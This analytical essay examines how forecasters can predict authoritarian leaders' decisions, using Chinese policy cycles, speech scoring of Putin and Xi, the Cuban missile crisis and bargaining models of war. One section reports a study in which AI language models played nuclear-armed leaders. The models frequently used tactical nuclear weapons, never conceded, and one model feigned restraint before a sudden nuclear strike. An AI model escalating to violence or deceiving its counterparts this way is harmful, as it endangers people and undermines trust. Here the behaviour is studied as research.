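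The two societies differ only in one person's private feelings. The day before, both an observer and the secret police would have seen ten obedient citizens in each. Officials may behave similarly, praising a policy they doubt until the leader hints that he doubts it too, then all turning against it at once.

Surveillance does not solve this. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that people who believe a government's AI is watching everything will feign loyalty more carefully, which makes the government's own measures of discontent less accurate. Lower-level officials add to the distortion by underreporting trouble when their superiors demand stability and exaggerating it when their superiors demand vigilance.

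Kuran's theory explains why a calm country might be close to collapse, but it does not help much in identifying which calm countries are. A country close to collapse can look just like a stable one, and most calm dictatorships stay calm from one year to the next. So a forecaster should not take quiet streets as proof of public support or as a reason to predict collapse.

### Crackdown and retreat in China

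Chinese domestic policy is easier to predict, because parts of it seem to move in a cycle. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes such a cycle in the government's regulation of technology companies. At first, officials leave the companies alone, because the leadership wants growth and no agency wants to act without a signal from above. Problems build up until they alarm the top leaders. When these leaders show their displeasure, agencies compete to look zealous and go too far. Investors flee and companies cut jobs, so the leaders call off the crackdown.

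The crackdown that began in 2020 followed this course. That November, regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba about $2.8 billion. That July they ordered app stores to remove Didi's ride-hailing app, days after the company listed in New York, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. By March 2022 Chinese technology shares had fallen so far that Vice-Premier Liu He's financial committee promised to support markets and finish the campaign soon.

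The end of zero-Covid, China's policy of stamping out every outbreak, was more abrupt. For almost three years local officials had enforced lockdowns and mass testing, and a red code on a phone health app could confine someone at home. Protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began.

Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as an example of "threshold whiplash". Any system that labels people as risky needs a cut-off, and lowering it catches more real threats but also more innocent people. Local officials answer to Beijing for stability, so they set the cut-off low. Anger builds up until Beijing suddenly loosens the rules.

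The argument fits the lockdowns better than it fits AI. In one example, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. No choice of cut-off would have prevented this, because the abuse was deliberate. The Omicron variant was also spreading faster than officials could contain it, so zero-Covid might have collapsed even without the protests.

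They also overstate their case when they say better AI cannot help. If ten people in a million are real threats, a system that is 99 percent accurate will flag about 10,000 innocent people, and one that is 99.99 percent accurate will flag about 100. The trade-off remains, but the mistakes might then be too rare to cause a backlash.

An observer who knew the cycle could have predicted the direction of policy. By the autumn of 2022, the lockdowns were expensive and unpopular and were no longer stopping the virus, so the government was far more likely to loosen than to tighten for years to come.

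The timing was much harder to predict. Xi defended zero-Covid at the party congress in October. In late November, economists at Goldman Sachs put the chance that China would reopen before April 2023 at about 30 percent. The big easing of Covid restrictions came less than two weeks later.

Knowing the cycle would not have helped much in predicting the month in which a tight phase would end. The technology crackdown lasted about 16 months and zero-Covid about 34, for an average of 25. If a tight phase has the same chance of ending in any month, that chance is about 4 percent. Forecasting 4 percent every month would give an average Brier score of 0.0384, only slightly better than the 0.0400 from always forecasting no change. Over two years, however, the chance that the phase will end is about 62 percent, so knowing the cycle is useful for forecasts of that length.

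The size of the change also surprised many analysts, who had expected a gradual reopening with time to vaccinate more of the elderly. Instead, the government gave up most of its controls within about a month, when only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster.

The timing can vary widely. In December 2023 regulators proposed limits on spending in video games, and shares of the largest games companies plunged. A month later the draft disappeared from the regulator's website. The direction also fit Zhang's cycle, but anyone expecting another 16-month campaign would have been badly wrong.

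Cycles are also easy to see in hindsight if one picks the policies that were reversed. China's internet censorship has tightened for two decades without a comparable retreat. In December 2022, while the government was lifting health controls, the police were detaining people who had protested against those controls. A more careful rule is to expect a retreat where controls hurt growth and do not protect the party's hold on power. That rule rests on a handful of cases, and it is hard to apply to AI, which the party values for growth and fears as a source of uncontrolled information.

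### Why "autocracies cannot innovate" failed

The belief that authoritarian countries could not innovate was a forecast based on regime type, and there were good arguments for it. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma", in which a ruler who keeps tight control holds back growth, and one who loosens control may lose power. Autocrats also tend to spend money on rewarding supporters rather than on research.

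According to the account Chatham House published, China's leaders escaped the dilemma by letting scientists and students join research networks abroad, keeping the economy stable enough to attract foreign investors, and tolerating private companies and strong universities under party oversight. Censors often made unwelcome information slow to load or buried it under other material instead of banning it.

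The old argument may have been right about what stifles innovation, but it was wrong that every autocracy must do those things. China's leaders could see the danger as well as their critics could, and they had strong reasons to avoid it. The average record of autocracies would not have shown that they would succeed.

The essay concedes that the success may not last. Critics say that Chinese innovation has yet to raise productivity much, and that companies are competing ferociously for shrinking profits. The old prediction might start to come true if the party stopped its scientists from working with foreigners, or squeezed private companies as hard as it did in 2021 and did not relent. A forecaster can watch for those policy changes directly, and will learn more from them than from the fact that China is an autocracy.

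## Can a leader's next decision be read from his record and his words?

Because regime type is a weak guide, analysts often study the leader himself. They score his speeches, examine his life before he took office, or follow the newspaper his party controls. These methods can describe how a leader usually talks and what his government wants the public to hear. They have rarely given clear warning of a major decision, and researchers found most of the methods' successes in hindsight.

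### Scoring a leader's verbs

In the early 1950s Nathan Leites studied Bolshevik writings to help American officials understand Soviet negotiators. He looked for the rules that Soviet leaders seemed to follow and called them an operational code. In 1969 the political scientist Alexander George turned the idea into ten questions about a leader's beliefs, such as whether politics is basically hostile and how much anyone can control events. Stephen Walker and his colleagues later found a way to answer the questions by counting verbs, which a computer can now do.

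The program looks for sentences in which someone does something to someone else. It notes whether the actor is the speaker's own side or another party, and then scores the verb:

| | Cooperative | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Words | support or appeal (+1), promise (+2) | oppose (−1), threaten (−2) |
| Deeds | reward (+3) | punish (−3) |

Researchers use these scores to calculate several indices, of which three get the most attention:

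- **View of others** = share of others' actions that are cooperative − share that are hostile
- **Own strategy** = share of one's own actions that are cooperative − share that are hostile
- **Sense of control** = one's own actions ÷ (one's own actions + others' actions)

Suppose a president gives this speech: "We lent our neighbours money after the flood. We support the peace talks, and we promise to open our ports. We oppose the new tariffs. The government next door welcomed our envoy, but it has threatened our fishermen and seized their boats."

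The president's side lends (+3), supports (+1), promises (+2) and opposes (−1). The neighbour welcomes (+1), threatens (−2) and seizes (−3).

- View of others: 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33
- Own strategy: 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.50
- Sense of control: 4 ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.57

The first two indices run from −1 to 1, so this president sees a fairly hostile neighbour but prefers to cooperate. He would get the same scores if he gave the same speech while secretly planning an invasion.

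The third index, which runs from 0 to 1, is more basically flawed because it measures how much of the speech is about the president's own side. Listing two more of his own good deeds would have raised it to 0.67 without giving him more control over anything.

### What Putin's speeches revealed

In *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, the political scientists Dyson and Parent (2018) scored more than a million words of Vladimir Putin's public remarks on foreign policy from 2000 to 2016. They compared him with eleven leaders of mainstream states and five leaders of "rogue" states.

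| Index | Putin | Mainstream leaders | Rogue leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of others | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Own strategy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Sense of control | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

On most subjects Putin talked like a conventional leader, but he was far more hostile when he talked about terrorism, and he talked about control unusually often. Dyson and Parent connected his focus on control with his time as a KGB officer in Dresden in 1989, when crowds threatened his building and Moscow sent no orders to help. They concluded that he was an opportunist who feared disorder and had no grand strategy.

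Putin's average score for his view of the United States, the European Union and NATO fell from 0.54 before 2014 to 0.22 from 2014 to 2016, but the drop came only after Russia intervened in Ukraine in 2014. Dyson and Parent took this as evidence that he adopted hostility to NATO afterwards to justify the intervention. He may instead have hidden his hostility until he had acted. Either way, someone watching the scores in early 2014 would have had no warning of the intervention.

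The scores were little better as a warning in 2022. In *The psychology of war*, Thiers compared Putin's 2000–2016 profile with two speeches he gave on 21 and 23 February 2022. Putin had become much more hostile and less confident of controlling events, and he put more faith in threats and punishment. But the invasion began the day after the second speech, more than three months after the CIA director's warning in Moscow. Thiers notes that Moscow had repeatedly denied any plan to invade before these speeches.

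The two speeches she compared with the earlier profile were also both about Ukraine, whereas the profile averaged Putin's scores across 13 topics, and those scores had always varied a lot by topic. So part of the apparent change may come from the choice of speeches.

Michael Kofman, one of the Russia specialists who warned of war in November 2021, had argued years earlier that Putin's public statements are a kind of theatre in support of whatever strategy he is pursuing. In *In His Own Words* (2017), Dyson and Parent accepted that their data almost certainly included some disingenuous speech and left out private deliberations. Their profile seems to describe well how Putin presented himself, but "fairly mainstream" would have been a badly wrong forecast in February 2022. Their point about control fits the invasion better, but it doesn't narrow the forecast much, because a leader who fears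 losing control might attack, wait or negotiate.

### What Xi's speeches revealed

In *Prospect theory, operational code analysis, and risk-taking behaviour*, Feng and He (2018) combined the sense-of-control index with prospect theory to explain how Chinese leaders behave in a crisis. Prospect theory holds that people take more risks when facing losses than when facing gains. A leader should therefore calm a crisis when he feels in control and be more willing to take risks when he feels he is losing control.

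In an analysis of 73 speeches by Xi Jinping, his sense of control scored about 0.11 higher in 2014 than in the years before he became leader. That year China also backed away from two confrontations. In May a Chinese state oil company placed a drilling rig in waters that Vietnam claims, and in July China withdrew it a month early. In August, according to the United States, a Chinese fighter flew within 100 feet of an American patrol plane. After both sides protested, China began negotiating rules for such encounters.

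Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, fits the same pattern. His index fell from 0.28 in 2011 to 0.14 in 2012, when China took a hard line against the Philippines and Japan over disputed islands.

The scores fit the outcomes neatly, but Feng and He chose four crises whose outcomes they already knew, and Hu's score for 2012 comes from only six speeches. Xi's average for 2014 covers the whole year, so the peaceful outcomes may have raised his score instead of the other way round. Once he was president, he also had more of his government's actions to talk about, which would push up the index even if he felt no more confident.

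Feng and He proposed a test for the future. If Xi starts taking more risks in crises, his index should drop as Hu's did. Suitable crises have since occurred. In June 2020 twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops, and in August 2022 China fired missiles around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. To run the test, someone would need to score the speeches Xi gave shortly before each crisis.

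There is already some reason for doubt. Feng and He also cited the removal of Xi's rivals as evidence that Xi was confident. By that measure he was stronger in 2020 and 2022 than in 2014, so he should have been more cautious.

A profile can also go out of date while the same leader is in power. An analysis in China Leadership Monitor divides Xi's foreign policy into three phases, in which he has alternated between taking the initiative and reacting to others. And what Xi says may not determine what China does. The Australian Department of Defence's *The Looking Glass* (2022) warns that outsiders look to official ideology because it is easy to find and so much else is hidden, which can make Chinese policy look more coherent than it is.

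### What a leader did before taking power

Biography has one advantage over speeches because a leader cannot easily change it to mislead foreigners. In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis looked for links between leaders' backgrounds and their later decisions to use force. They studied more than 2,000 leaders since 1875, recording such things as military service, combat, education and membership of a rebel group.

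Horowitz and Stam had reported a year earlier that the leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. One explanation is that military service makes force seem a normal tool, while combat also teaches people the harm it does. Former rebels have already taken a huge risk and won, which may make them more willing to take another.

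Xi belongs to the group of leaders who served in the military but saw no combat. From 1979 to 1982 he worked in uniform as a secretary to Geng Biao, a senior defence official. Yet China has not gone to war since he took power in 2012. This doesn't disprove the finding, because even leaders in the riskier groups start no war in most years, and the same is true of the more belligerent regimes.

A leader's background doesn't change from year to year, so it can't help predict when he will act. Putin had the same background when he offered the United States help after the September 11 attacks in 2001 as when he invaded Ukraine. The objection about military juntas also applies here, since countries that expect to fight may be more likely to choose soldiers as leaders.

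Biography is most useful when a leader has no record in office. If Xi were replaced, his successor's background would be among the few things outsiders could check.

### Reading the front page

A party newspaper can reveal what a whole government is preparing to do. Senior Chinese officials choose subjects for the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official paper, and approve its most important editorials. The party often uses it to prepare the public for a new policy. Chan and Zhong (2018), in *Reading China*, used this habit to build the Policy Change Index, which works as follows:

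1. They collected almost two million articles published between 1946 and March 2019, with the page on which each appeared.
2. They train a model on five years of articles to guess which ones ran on the front page. Fewer than one article in eight did.
3. They give the model the next three months of articles and score its guesses.
4. They compare this score with how well the model did on articles from the earlier five years. The size of the gap is the index.
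5. They move everything forward by three months and start again.

For example, a model might score 0.70 on the old articles. If it scores 0.69 on the new ones, the gap is 0.01, and the editors are probably choosing front-page stories much as before. If it scores 0.50, the gap is 0.20, and their priorities have probably changed. Chan and Zhong also count an unusually high score as a surprise. The index doesn't show what the new priorities are, so a person has to read the articles that the model got wrong.

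The index, which starts in 1951, rises around several turning points: the Great Leap Forward in 1958, the Cultural Revolution in 1966, the economic reforms of 1978, a faster phase of reform in 1993 and a slower one in 2005. Chan and Zhong report that it often rose months before the policy changed. In May 1978 the newspaper published an article arguing that practice was the only test of truth, which implied that Mao's instructions were not. The reforms began about seven months later.

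Accounts of the algorithm's misses conflict. According to the South China Morning Post's *Predicting Beijing’s thinking with the help of artificial intelligence and People’s Daily*, it failed to predict the Cultural Revolution and the violent crackdown on protesters in 1989. But the April 2019 version of Chan and Zhong's paper counts the Cultural Revolution as a successful prediction. The researchers may have changed the model between versions, in which case at least one of its historical successes depends on choices they made long after the event.

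The index covers about 270 quarters. Its value to a forecaster also depends on how often it gave false alarms, rising when no major change followed.

Later predictions are better evidence, because they were made before anyone knew the outcome. The Mercatus Center's *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China’s Next Moves* describes two. In spring 2019 the *People's Daily* was becoming more hawkish about trade, and the index suggested that China would make no large concessions to the United States. Trade talks between the two countries collapsed two weeks later. In 2020 the newspaper began to emphasise military power far more than usual, and a few months later China sent fighter jets across the middle of the Taiwan Strait and confronted Indian troops.

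Zhong worked at the Mercatus Center, so this account is not independent of the index, and it lists only successes. The 2020 warning was also vague, since many events could have counted as "some form of military aggression".

A human reader of the *People's Daily* can easily misjudge what the government will do next. In October 2022 the newspaper published commentaries defending zero-Covid on three consecutive days, and the government abandoned the policy less than two months later.

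Chan and Zhong acknowledge that the index may miss changes that the government does not want to publicise. It might therefore detect a national campaign to replace foreign AI chips, because officials and companies would need instructions. It would be much less likely to detect a secret AI project or a plan to steal a rival's model.

### Does backing down once mean backing down again?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether observers can use a government's past firmness or weakness to predict how it will act in the next crisis. An example is the inference that Putin was bluffing again in the winter of 2021–22, because Russia had pulled back many of its troops near Ukraine the previous spring.

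In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that governments rarely get a reputation for weakness among their enemies, because people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they welcome by circumstances. They see a rival who stands firm as stubborn, but if he backs down, they decide that he had no choice this time and might fight next time. Mercer found support for this pattern in European crises before the First World War.

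Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied how leaders judged threats in the crises before the Second World War and in the Cold War confrontations over Berlin and Cuba. The leaders mostly asked whether the other side had the power to carry out its threat and enough at stake to do so. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet American and British officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

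Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagreed in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They pointed out that studying decisions during crises leaves out the cases where reputation matters most, those in which a country's reputation for firmness keeps its rivals from starting a crisis. When they looked at the wider pattern of disputes, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to be challenged later.

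In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth used two survey experiments, including one about a conflict between the United States and China, to test whether a reputation for resolve belongs to the country or to its leader. A country's past behaviour had a large effect on how resolved people expected it to be, and the leader's own past had a moderate one. The leader's past mattered more when he had more influence over the decision. This suggests that people would judge a personalist regime largely by its leader's record, and that a new leader there would inherit little of his predecessor's reputation.

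These studies examine whether observers expect a country that has backed down to do so again, but none shows that this expectation is correct. Survey respondents can all agree and all be wrong. The pattern Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found is consistent with rivals reading the past correctly, but a common cause, such as a weakness that the statistics do not fully capture, may lead some countries both to back down and to attract challenges.

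To find out whether the inference is correct, researchers would have to take countries in a second crisis and check whether those that yielded in the first were more likely to yield again, with similar power and stakes. This is hard, because rivals choose whom to challenge and when. (Some scholars doubt that anyone can know a great power's intentions at all.)

Backing down can also make a government less likely to back down again. In May 1975, less than two weeks after the fall of Saigon, Cambodian forces seized an American cargo ship, the *Mayaguez*. President Gerald Ford sent in the marines, partly to show that the United States would still fight. A forecast that Washington would avoid force in the region after Vietnam would have been wrong, partly because the retreat gave Ford a reason to use force.

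The finding that matters depends on whose decisions one is trying to predict. If American officials believe that China will back down because it did so before, their belief helps predict what the United States will do even if it is wrong, but it helps predict what China will do only if it is right.

### Language models in the leader's chair

Some researchers now ask AI language models to play the leaders in a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War. One state had better technology but weaker conventional forces, while the other had a stronger army and a leader comfortable with risk. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear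 war.

The models played 21 games. Some had a deadline and others were open-ended, and the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. GPT-5.2 was passive when it had plenty of time and aggressive when time was about to run out. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not completely separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

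One game shows how reputation can mislead. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of making threats without carrying them out, and predicted that it would stick to conventional weapons. On the next turn GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into all-out war.

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, ran a simpler test on an older group of models. He described five imaginary conflicts, varied details such as public support and expected casualties, and had each model rate its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. Public support and the chance of victory had the largest effect on most models' ratings. But the average rating ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. So two models' ratings can rise and fall with broadly the same factors and still be far apart.

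When a model stands in for Xi or Putin, the simulated decision depends on which company's model the analyst uses. This is a serious problem, because an analyst who runs the simulation on a single model may learn more about the model than about the leader.

The models also never made even a minimal concession in any of Payne's 21 games, though they sometimes reduced the violence. Real leaders do sometimes concede, as Khrushchev did when he took his missiles out of Cuba in 1962 and China did when it removed its oil rig in 2014. A simulated leader who never concedes would have mispredicted both decisions, and would be a poor guide to whether a government might accept limits on its AI.

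Simulations can still help analysts think of moves they had overlooked, especially if the analysts run the same crisis on several models and treat disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty. Before anyone uses simulations to estimate probabilities, researchers should test them as they would other AI forecasters, on decisions that real leaders have yet to make, and compare the answers with a forecast of no change.

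## Why do established patterns fail when the stakes are highest?

Established patterns often fail when the stakes are highest because most of a government's record comes from lower-stakes situations. A government may have been cautious only because it had little to gain by taking risks, or it may have kept small promises so that others would believe it about something more important. Rivals also adjust to what they can predict about each other, so the wars that still break out tend to come from what they could not predict.

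### The missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began sending large numbers of weapons to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's government had defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs the year before. American analysts had to judge whether the shipments would include nuclear missiles able to reach the United States. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a special estimate finished on 19 September, concluded that Moscow's main aim was to protect Castro from an American attack.

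The analysts thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. They wrote that medium-range missiles there would give it a considerable military advantage but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and far riskier than anything Moscow had done before. They thought even a submarine base was more likely. An earlier estimate, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, had also judged Soviet bases in the Caribbean unlikely because of the risks.

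The first Soviet missiles had already reached Cuba. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed their launch sites, and two weeks later, after the superpowers had come close to war, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), arguing that his analysts had almost nothing to go on. In the six months before the photographs, human observers supplied more than a thousand pieces of information about Cuba. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could relate to the missiles, and Kent thought that at most three of them should have given anyone pause, but none had arrived by 19 September.

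Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier Cold War crises, and the analysts assumed that Moscow knew how angry Americans were about a communist Cuba. They found it incredible that the Soviets would take such a risk there. Kent admitted that his office "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

Kent was right that one wrong forecast does not discredit a method. But his analysts, like most, gave no probability, so nobody can measure how wrong they were.

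Others judged the estimate more harshly. In 1963 a presidential advisory board criticized the intelligence agencies' work before the photographs, and the CIA's own *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks the estimate among the greatest blunders of its kind. Smith's *The Perils of Analysis* (2007) argues that Kent's analysts never tested their assumption that Moscow understood the American mood, and that they expected Khrushchev to think like a Western politician.

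Kent guessed that after the Bay of Pigs and the building of the Berlin Wall, the Soviet leaders had come to see the United States as weak. Smith cites later historical research suggesting that Khrushchev instead saw the United States as aggressive and feared it would invade Cuba. He expected that Washington would not dare to attack once the missiles were ready to fire. So the analysts had correctly identified his main aim but did not see that it could lead him to send missiles.

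The CIA's director, John McCone, expected Soviet missiles in Cuba and told senior officials so on 10 August. He thought the new anti-aircraft defences there made most sense if they protected something more valuable. He was reasoning from what the Soviets were building rather than from their past conduct. Some scholars doubt that this one correct judgment holds any general lesson.

The Soviet record was also less consistent than it looked. In 1959 the Soviet army had secretly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany for several months, as historians Matthias Uhl and Vladimir Ivkin later documented. An analyst who knew this would have had a precedent, although a much less risky one, since East Germany was already full of Soviet troops.

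### Saving a surprise for the right moment

A government can also break with its record without changing character or making a mistake. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, studied resources that a government risks losing once it uses them, such as double agents, cracked codes and new weapons. During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled Germany's spies in Britain and had them send home a good deal of accurate information so that German commanders would trust them. In 1944 it used the spies to persuade the commanders that the main Allied landing would come near Calais instead of in Normandy.

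How long should a government wait before using such a resource? The following is a simplified version of the problem, not Axelrod's own model:

- In each period the government has one occasion to deceive its rival. It can see the stakes, meaning how much it would gain, and these are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
- It can deceive only once, because its rival will never trust it again.
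- Each period of delay multiplies the value of a future gain by *d*, a number below 1. A patient government that feels secure in power has a *d* close to 1.

The government should deceive only when the stakes exceed a threshold, *t*, equal to the value of saving the deception for later. Let *V* be the value of having the deception still unused at the start of a period, so that *t* = *dV*. With probability *t* the stakes fall below the threshold, and the government keeps something worth *t*. Otherwise it deceives and gains (1 + *t*)/2 on average. Therefore:

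*V* = *t* × *t* + (1 − *t*) × (1 + *t*)/2 = (1 + *t*²)/2

Replacing *V* with *t*/*d* and solving for *t* gives:

*t* = (1 − √(1 − *d*²))/*d*

The more patient the government, the longer it behaves well and the more it gains when it stops:

| *d* | Threshold | Average stakes when it deceives | Average number of periods until it deceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 2.7 |
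| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 7.6 |

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a government is waiting in this way, with a *d* of 0.99, and an 80 percent chance that it would never deceive anyone. She sees it keep its word on 50 occasions, all with stakes below 0.87. Either kind of government would have kept its word every time, so her estimate should still be 20 percent.

An analyst who only counted past cases would be far more confident that the pattern will hold than one who also considered the stakes. If an event has not happened in 50 tries, a common rule puts its chance on the next try at 1 in 52, or about 2 percent. When the stakes are 0.95, that estimate is too low by a factor of ten.

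She would have learned more from a single earlier occasion with stakes of 0.95 than from all 50 of the others. A waiting government would have deceived then, so one that kept its word could not be waiting. A long enough record may reassure her even if she cannot see the stakes. The chance that stakes never exceed 0.87 in 20 random periods is only about 6 percent, so 20 clean periods would lower her estimate from 20 percent to about 1.4 percent. A clean record should reassure her only if it is likely to include occasions as important as the one she is forecasting.

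These results assume a patient government. A leader who fears losing office, or who expects his rival to discover the secret soon, has a low *d* and will not wait for high stakes before deceiving. If his *d* is 0.5, a clean record at stakes of 0.4 is good evidence that he isn't planning to deceive.

These explanations also assume that deception works only once. In 2014 Russia denied that the soldiers seizing Crimea were its own and admitted they were within weeks, yet in early 2022 several governments were still unsure what it would do in Ukraine. A government that can deceive repeatedly has less reason to save deception for when the stakes are high, so its conduct in small matters should be more informative.

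Axelrod warned that leaders may be most overconfident about their opponents just when the stakes become large. He also argued that better observation technology may make surprise easier. A government that watches its rival closely may come to rely on the routines it sees. Before the war of October 1973, Egypt's army repeatedly massed near the Suez Canal for exercises, and in May Israel took costly precautions against an attack that did not come. When Egyptian troops gathered again that autumn, Israeli military intelligence considered war unlikely until the day of the attack.

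Cuba fits this account only partly. The Soviet government worked hard to deceive. According to Heitchue (2022), officials carried every message about the deployment by hand. They named the operation Anadyr, after a town in the far north-east of Siberia, so that even their own colleagues would think it was an Arctic exercise. But there is little sign that Khrushchev had been cautious for years to make this deception work. A later CIA study examined why Moscow had thought the venture carried little risk. The simpler explanation is that in earlier crises he could not have gained so much at what seemed so little risk.

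In either case, analysts had no record of how he behaved when he thought he could gain that much. Forecasters of an AI race have the same problem. China's handling of Nvidia's H200 chips shows how its government behaves when a supply of useful hardware is at stake. It shows much less about what the government would do if it thought it was about to win or lose a decisive lead, and it is also consistent with China hiding its aims while it is weak.

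### Why wars are hard to foresee

War is destructive, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer a settlement close to that outcome over fighting. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that one reason governments sometimes fail to settle is that they hide their real strength or resolve in order to get a better deal.

For example, suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, the stronger country has a 60 percent chance of taking all of it and will bear costs of 10, so it expects to gain 60 − 10 = 50. It does not know how much its rival fears a war:

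- A determined rival would bear costs of only 5. It expects 40 − 5 = 35 from fighting, so it will let the stronger country have up to 65.
- A reluctant rival would bear costs of 25. It expects 40 − 25 = 15 from fighting, so it will let the stronger country have up to 85.

The stronger country thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival is reluctant to fight. If it demands 65, either kind of rival will accept. If it demands 85, a reluctant rival will accept but a determined one will fight, and war is worth 50 to the stronger country. Demanding 85 therefore yields an average of 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 50 = 71. Since this is more than 65, the stronger country demands 85, and war breaks out 40 percent of the time.

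A forecaster who knows only what both countries know can do no better than predict a 40 percent chance each time. Her average Brier score is then 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 she would get by always predicting 50 percent.

The stronger country would also see any public sign of the rival's determination that she might hope to find, such as a mobilisation that a reluctant country would never pay for. It would then demand 65, the rival would accept, and there would be no war.

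Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that if governments bargain over everything they can both foresee, the causes of war must lie in what they cannot foresee. In a statistical model, those causes fall into the error term, which covers whatever the model's variables cannot explain. Gartzke thought researchers might become quite good at predicting crises, but would do little better than chance at predicting which crises would lead to war.

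In *Testing War in the Error Term*, Coletta and Gartzke (2003) later corrected a mistake in Gartzke's proof. After the correction, large samples appeared less useful for testing rational explanations for war than Gartzke had first thought, so collecting more cases may not settle the matter.

Some wars may still be predictable, because the argument depends on two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the forecaster knows only what both sides know. In the winter of 2021–22, however, American intelligence agencies had evidence of Russia's plans that others lacked or did not believe. The second is that leaders weigh the costs of war for their country. A leader who expects a war to save his own position may refuse a settlement that would suit his country.

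Some wars may also break out even though both sides see them coming. Another of Fearon's explanations is that a government may be unable to promise convincingly that it will keep a deal. If one country is about to become much stronger, its rival may not trust it to honour today's terms later, and may launch a preventive attack to stop it from gaining that strength. Shifts in power are often visible in advance, so forecasters may be able to identify when this danger is high, even if they can't tell when an attack will come.

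Many decisions in an AI race also do not result from failed bargaining between rivals. The Chinese government, for example, can merge its AI companies or turn away foreign chips without another government's consent. Gartzke's argument gives no reason to think those decisions are especially hard to predict. It applies more directly to a confrontation in which one country demands that another stop a project and neither knows how far the other will go.

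### Can great powers know each other's intentions?

Some scholars go further and doubt that great powers can ever be confident about each other's intentions. Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He concludes that great powers will keep competing because none can safely assume that the others are peaceful.

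In a later book, Rosato examines cases that others consider examples of trust, including relations between Britain and the United States as they drew closer, and between Washington and Moscow at the end of the Cold War. He argues that even then the governments mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. One chapter, *Against Optimism*, disputes the claim that many weak clues can add up to a dependable judgment. As with warnings of war, a government that wants to look peaceful can fake many of the clues at once.

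Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015). All four had already argued in books that states have more ways to judge each other than Rosato allows.

Glaser and Kydd stress actions that an aggressive government would be unwilling to take just to appear peaceful. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd applied this idea to Soviet concessions at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for instance, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return.

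Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive. She believes a peaceful government would make a cut of this size 60 percent of the time and an aggressive one 10 percent of the time. If the government makes the cut, the chance that it is peaceful rises from 50 percent to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 percent.

Haas and Owen put more weight on ideology. Haas argued in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005) that leaders see a state as more threatening the further its ideology is from their own. Owen argued in *Liberal Peace, Liberal War* (1997) that liberals trust states they regard as liberal. Ideology therefore helps predict what leaders will believe about a rival, but those beliefs may be wrong. It also gives little reason to expect trust between the United States and China, whose governments have very different ideologies.

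Rosato's doubts become more serious as the stakes grow. If he claims only that certainty is impossible, a forecaster need not worry much, because she works with probabilities and a rise from 50 to 86 percent is valuable. But an aggressive government that hopes for a large enough prize will also make large cuts to its forces to win its rival's trust. If it would do so half the time, the observer in the example should raise her estimate only from 50 to about 55 percent. Such a gesture is therefore convincing only if an aggressive government would lose more by making it than it could hope to gain by deceiving its rival.

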